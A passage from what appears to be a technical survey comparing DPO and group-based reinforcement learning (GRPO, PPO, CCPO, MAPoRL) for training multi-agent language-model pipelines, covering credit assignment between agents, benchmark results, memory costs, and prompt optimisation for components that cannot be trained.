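A limit on how far probabilities can change in one step keeps the update small, often together with a KL penalty. *Dr. MAS* and *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) both describe versions that give every component the same advantage. The second paper notes that this avoids the need for a critic, an extra network that predicts scores, because training one takes a lot of compute and is unstable with large language models.

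Suppose the travel assistant runs eight times on one request and two itineraries are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct run has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed run −0.58. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the models learn nothing from that request.

If a group has two runs, one scoring 1 and the other 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. The update then points in the same direction as the SysDPO-Direct gradient for that pair, but its weight is different. The weight shrinks in DPO as the margin grows, but stays constant in the reinforcement learning update. A constant weight ruined the model when Rafailov and colleagues tried it on stored pairs. It does less harm with fresh runs, because an output that has become very unlikely stops appearing, so training stops lowering its probability.

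GRPO therefore has the same credit problem as SysDPO-Direct. If the tool user succeeds despite a bad plan, the planner receives the same positive advantage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding as a problem that shared rewards do not solve.

Pipelines also create a new source of noise, because a component may write more often in some runs than in others. Suppose it writes once in each of the two successful runs but three times in each of the six failed ones. Its positive advantages total 3.5 and its negative ones −10.4, so training mostly pushes its outputs down, whatever their quality. The survey describes research that found unmodified GRPO unstable with several agents and restored convergence by normalising the advantages for each agent separately.

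*Stronger-MAS* (2025) argues that outputs can be compared fairly only if they respond to identical prompts, which they rarely do after the first step of a pipeline. When one model writes code and another writes tests, each sees a different history in every run. The remedy is to branch at each turn by sampling several outputs from the same history, as MALT does to label its preference pairs. Mismatched prompts matter less in reinforcement learning than in DPO. Subtracting an average reward taken over other histories mainly makes the update noisier, whereas in DPO the partition functions no longer cancel, and omitting them changes what the model learns.

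### MAPoRL: training a discussion

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains models to discuss a question. Each model first answers alone. In every later turn, it reads all the earlier answers and writes a new one. A majority vote after the last turn decides the result.

A separately trained verifier estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The reward for an answer combines its own verifier score with the scores of later answers, which it may have influenced. If $v_{t,a}$ is the score of model $a$'s answer in turn $t$, and $\bar v_{t'}$ is the average score of all the answers in a later turn $t'$, the reward is

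$$R_{t,a} = \frac{v_{t,a} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later turns. With $\gamma = 1$ and one turn left, an answer with a score of 0.2 receives a reward of 0.5 if the next answers score 0.8 on average. A wrong answer can therefore receive a reward if it helps the discussion. The models learn through PPO, which uses a critic to estimate future rewards.

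The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained two copies over three turns and tested three copies together. They left the first turn untrained to separate skill at discussion from skill at the task. To test whether skill at discussion transfers, they trained on one task and tested on another. The two tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K) and judging whether one statement follows from another (ANLI).

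| Test | Models | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| ANLI | Trained on mathematics | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

Part of the gap in the third turn comes from the untrained models getting worse. Compared with the untrained models' best turn, training gains 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on ANLI. The GSM8K gain is probably real, but with 1,200 test questions the ANLI gain could be due to chance.

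The models seem to have learned to use each other's answers. When models trained and tested on GSM8K answered without discussion, they scored 60.4% and 61.1%, about the same as the original model's 60.9%. Extra rewards for persuading others or correcting oneself made little difference. The largest effect Park and colleagues report is a 17.2% relative improvement in how often the majority changed for the better, from 1.51 to 1.77 percentage points.

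They also fine-tuned the model on 1,280 successful discussions, the best tenth of 12,800. Accuracy fell by about 11 points in both the second and third turns. This shows that fine-tuning on good discussions alone can lower accuracy, but it does not test preference training, which would also have used the bad ones. They did not include a DPO baseline in the main experiments, although they could easily have used the verifier's scores to turn the 12,800 discussions into preference pairs.

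Park and colleagues argue that models must adapt to each other to learn to collaborate. They support this with a simplified game in which collaborating is worthwhile only if the players do it often enough. A player trained with a fixed partner who collaborated 50% to 70% of the time tended to act alone, while two players who both adapted collaborated much more.

### Rewarding a model for the difference it makes

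Few methods assign credit between agents. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 credit-assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026, and only four are for multiple agents.

One way to assign credit to an agent is to estimate how the result would change without its contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a Thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a Solver, which reads that reasoning and answers. The method, CCPO, runs the pair four times on each question and has the Solver answer four more times alone. The Thinker's credit for a run is the pair's score minus a score from the Solver alone. It is +1 if only the pair was right, −1 if only the lone Solver was right, and 0 otherwise. CCPO rescales these credits and compares them within the group, as in GRPO.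 The Solver's reward combines its scores with and without the Thinker, giving more weight to the joint score if the Thinker has been helpful.

The aim is sensible, but the calculation for the Thinker has a weakness. Here is an invented group of four runs:

| Run | Pair's score | Solver alone | Advantage with a shared reward | Thinker's credit in CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
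| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The Thinker gets the same credit in runs 1 and 4, although its message led to a right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. The lone Solver never saw either message, so its scores are paired with the messages by chance. Subtracting the lone Solver's average score from all four runs would remove this noise, but the comparison within the group would then cancel that average.

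Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the lone Solver's score doesn't change the average gradient and can make gradient estimates less noisy. But their proof compares CCPO with subtracting nothing, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's average score. The counterfactual scores seem to add noise rather than information to the choice between the Thinker's messages on a given question.

The experiments show small gains over a shared reward. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training on other problems of the same kind.

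| Model | Untrained pair | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (base) | 46.4% | 78.0% | 79.4% | – |

CCPO leads by 1.0 to 2.2 points, but each figure comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about two points. CCPO scores higher in 13 of 18 comparisons when four other mathematics tests are included, though some of these tests have very few questions. On AMC23, where one question appears to be worth 2.5 points, CCPO gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. When Olmo 3 was trained with GSPO, a related optimiser, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.0% for a shared reward. CCPO also requires extra answers from the Solver, and Li and colleagues did not give the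 baseline the same compute.

The last column shows that the Thinker's message adds 1.4 to 4.6 points. Without it, the trained Solver still beats the untrained pair in all three cases, so a better Solver accounts for much of the benefit of training.

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less noisy comparison. Three generators answer a question, and critics then read the answers and write their own. A critic's advantage is its reward minus the generators' average accuracy on that question, so it gains most by being right where they were wrong. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 39.9% to 41.9%. Two single models trained on much more data scored 43.1% and 44.3%.

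### A direct comparison

Few experiments train the same pipeline with both DPO and reinforcement learning. Controlled comparisons on single models are easier to find. For example, *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with each method.

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with GRPO for training the planner in a two-model pipeline. The planner, a language model with 14 billion parameters, turns an instruction such as "craft a furnace" into a list of steps. A small network trained with PPO then carries out the steps in a game similar to Minecraft. For DPO, the researchers run several plans for each instruction many times, then pair plans that succeed more often with plans that succeed less often.

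| Planner | Success rate | Unsolved instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11% | 234 |
| GRPO | 18% | 175 |
| DPO | 21% | 166 |

Volovikova and colleagues suggest that DPO won because success rates vary a lot between instructions, while the planner only needs to rank plans for the same instruction. This explanation is not fully convincing, because standard GRPO also compares outputs only within an instruction and rescales their scores. They report no error bars for the three-point gap, which is small compared with the gain from either method.

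Their other results are stronger evidence that training the planner helps. With a fixed planner, the success rate stopped improving at about 30%, even when the network was trained for longer. With a planner trained by DPO and the same amount of reinforcement learning, the rate was 36%, and on new combinations of goals it rose from 11% to 17%. DPO and reinforcement learning can thus train different components of the same pipeline.

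### What each method requires

| | DPO for pipelines | Group-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Which of two outputs is better | A score for every run |
| Runs | Stored runs are enough | New runs throughout training |
| Intermediate outputs | Recorded, or estimated by sampling | Always known |
| Extra models during training | Reference models | Reference models for a KL penalty, and a reward model if no program can check results |
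| Requests on which every run fails | Useful if one failure is better than another | Useful only if the scores differ |

DPO takes little compute when it trains on stored runs, but those runs limit what a developer can learn about which actions deserve credit. Zhang proves that when something missing from the log influenced a component's action, the developer may not be able to tell from the log even whether the action helped or harmed. A developer who can run the pipeline again can test this by trying two actions from the same point. Zhang warns that feeding the same text back into a model isn't always enough to recreate that point, since the web pages or databases the pipeline uses may have changed.

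Direct preference losses and reinforcement learning both compute log-probabilities for the components they train, and both need only samples from frozen ones. But reinforcement learning scores runs that the pipeline has just produced, so the drafts are known and it doesn't have to sum over possible ones, as SysDPO-Sampling does. A diffusion model's denoising steps are also on record, and each has a simple probability. However, this form of reinforcement learning cannot use a good answer that a person or another pipeline wrote.

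How much memory DPO saves depends on which reinforcement learning method it is compared with. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts four models in PPO-style training: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. For a pipeline of two trained models with separate critics and a shared reward model, the total is seven. SysDPO-Direct needs four models for the same pipeline, or two if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance. GRPO also needs only two if a program checks the results and there is no KL penalty.

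The remaining problem is the time and compute needed to generate runs. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO must finish and score a whole group of runs before it can learn from any of them. One slow run holds up the rest, which is a bigger problem when models call tools over many turns.

### Loops and routing

Wang and colleagues use a fixed acyclic graph for SysDPO, so the developer decides in advance which component receives which output. Such a graph can represent a fixed number of revisions, but not a coder and a tester that keep working until the tests pass, or a model that decides which specialist to ask next.

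Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model such systems as decentralised decision processes. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses a version in which each agent keeps its own context and acts on what it has observed, and all agents share a reward. The agents don't need to act in a fixed order, because each action adds a term to the log-probability of the run.

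The same is true of DPO on recorded runs. Suppose one run needed two rounds of testing and the other needed five. Each still has a well-defined probability if the log includes every model output and routing choice, and the partition function cancels because both runs respond to the same request. The restriction to acyclic graphs therefore comes from how Wang and colleagues set up the problem, not from the loss for recorded runs. But the margin is harder to control when runs have very different lengths, and runs without recorded intermediate outputs would require a sum over every possible route.

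Reinforcement learning can describe free routing but may not learn it. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which more than 100,000 tools belong to different agents. Each agent knows only its own tools and its neighbours, so a request may have to pass through several agents to reach the right tool. A four-billion-parameter model completed 0.8% of tasks after fine-tuning on successful runs and 0.5% after further training with GRPO.

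The reward also counted efficiency, and the model's efficiency score rose from 36 to 57. It seems to have learned to search more efficiently without learning to find the tools. Forwarding every request to all neighbours solved 41% of tasks with a larger, untrained model. That model solved 54% when it had information about the network and a memory of earlier searches.

### Where each method works best

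The case for DPO is strongest when judgements are comparative, scarce and already collected. Suppose a travel company has 5,000 customer choices between pairs of itineraries, along with the queries and plans that produced each itinerary. SysDPO-Direct can train on them immediately. Reinforcement learning would first need a reward model, and 5,000 choices may be too few to train one that stays accurate as the pipeline is optimised for high scores. Asking people to score the runs directly would take far more work. For example, one pass of CCPO over its 7,500 training problems requires scoring about 60,000 answers.

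A program that compares each answer with a known solution can easily produce 60,000 scores. Reinforcement learning is the better choice when results can be checked like this and runs take little compute, as with a coder and a tester working on short programs. The pipeline can find solutions that no stored run contains, and its scores always reflect how the components currently work together. Fresh runs also help parallel models settle on compatible behaviour, as in the two-bit example. Evidence from single models also supports using reinforcement learning here, since well-tuned PPO beat DPO when the reward was good.

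In intermediate cases, a developer can run DPO on fresh pairs judged by a person or a model. This keeps comparative judgements but loses the convenience of stored data.

### Components whose weights cannot be trained

A developer who can use a commercial model only through its provider's interface cannot train it with either method, but can still change its prompt. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes natural-language feedback as a promising addition to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, especially for systems that provide no gradients.

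Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ADOPT*, optimise all the prompts in a pipeline using only scores and correct answers for the final output. Each round works as follows:

1. The pipeline runs on 50 training examples, and the program selects up to five successes and five failures.

2. A language model studies the pipeline's code, prompts and successful runs, and describes how each step affects the final output.

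3. For each failure, it explains what is wrong with the final output and turns this into advice for each step. It then writes an improved output for that step.

4. An ordinary prompt optimiser uses the improved outputs to propose several new prompts for each step.

5. A search tries combinations of these prompts on the whole pipeline and keeps the best one.

The method also estimates how much each step's new prompt contributed by averaging its effect over different combinations of old and new prompts. Steps that contribute more get more candidate prompts in the next round.

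With Qwen2.5-72B in every step, ADOPT scored highest on all five pipelines tested, beating the best alternative by two to six points. On HotPotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, it reached 69%, compared with 63% for GEPA, another prompt optimiser, and 52% for simple prompts. Choosing the prompts without testing combinations reduced ADOPT's score to 62%, because a prompt that improves one step may not suit the others. Estimating contributions barely affected accuracy but cut token use from 8.6 million to 5.5 million.

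TextGrad and Trace, two earlier methods, pass written criticism backwards from each step to the one before. Zhao and colleagues left them out of the tests on three pipelines with loops because neither method naturally supports loops.

Prompt optimisation shares preference training's central problem of improving several components from a judgement of the final output alone, although it has no likelihoods, reference models or KL penalty. ADOPT produces something close to preference pairs, each with an original and an improved output for the same input, so a developer with access to a component's weights could train it on them with DPO. The labels would be less reliable than MALT's, because a language model only predicts that the improved output would have led to a better result. Running the later steps on both outputs would test that prediction.
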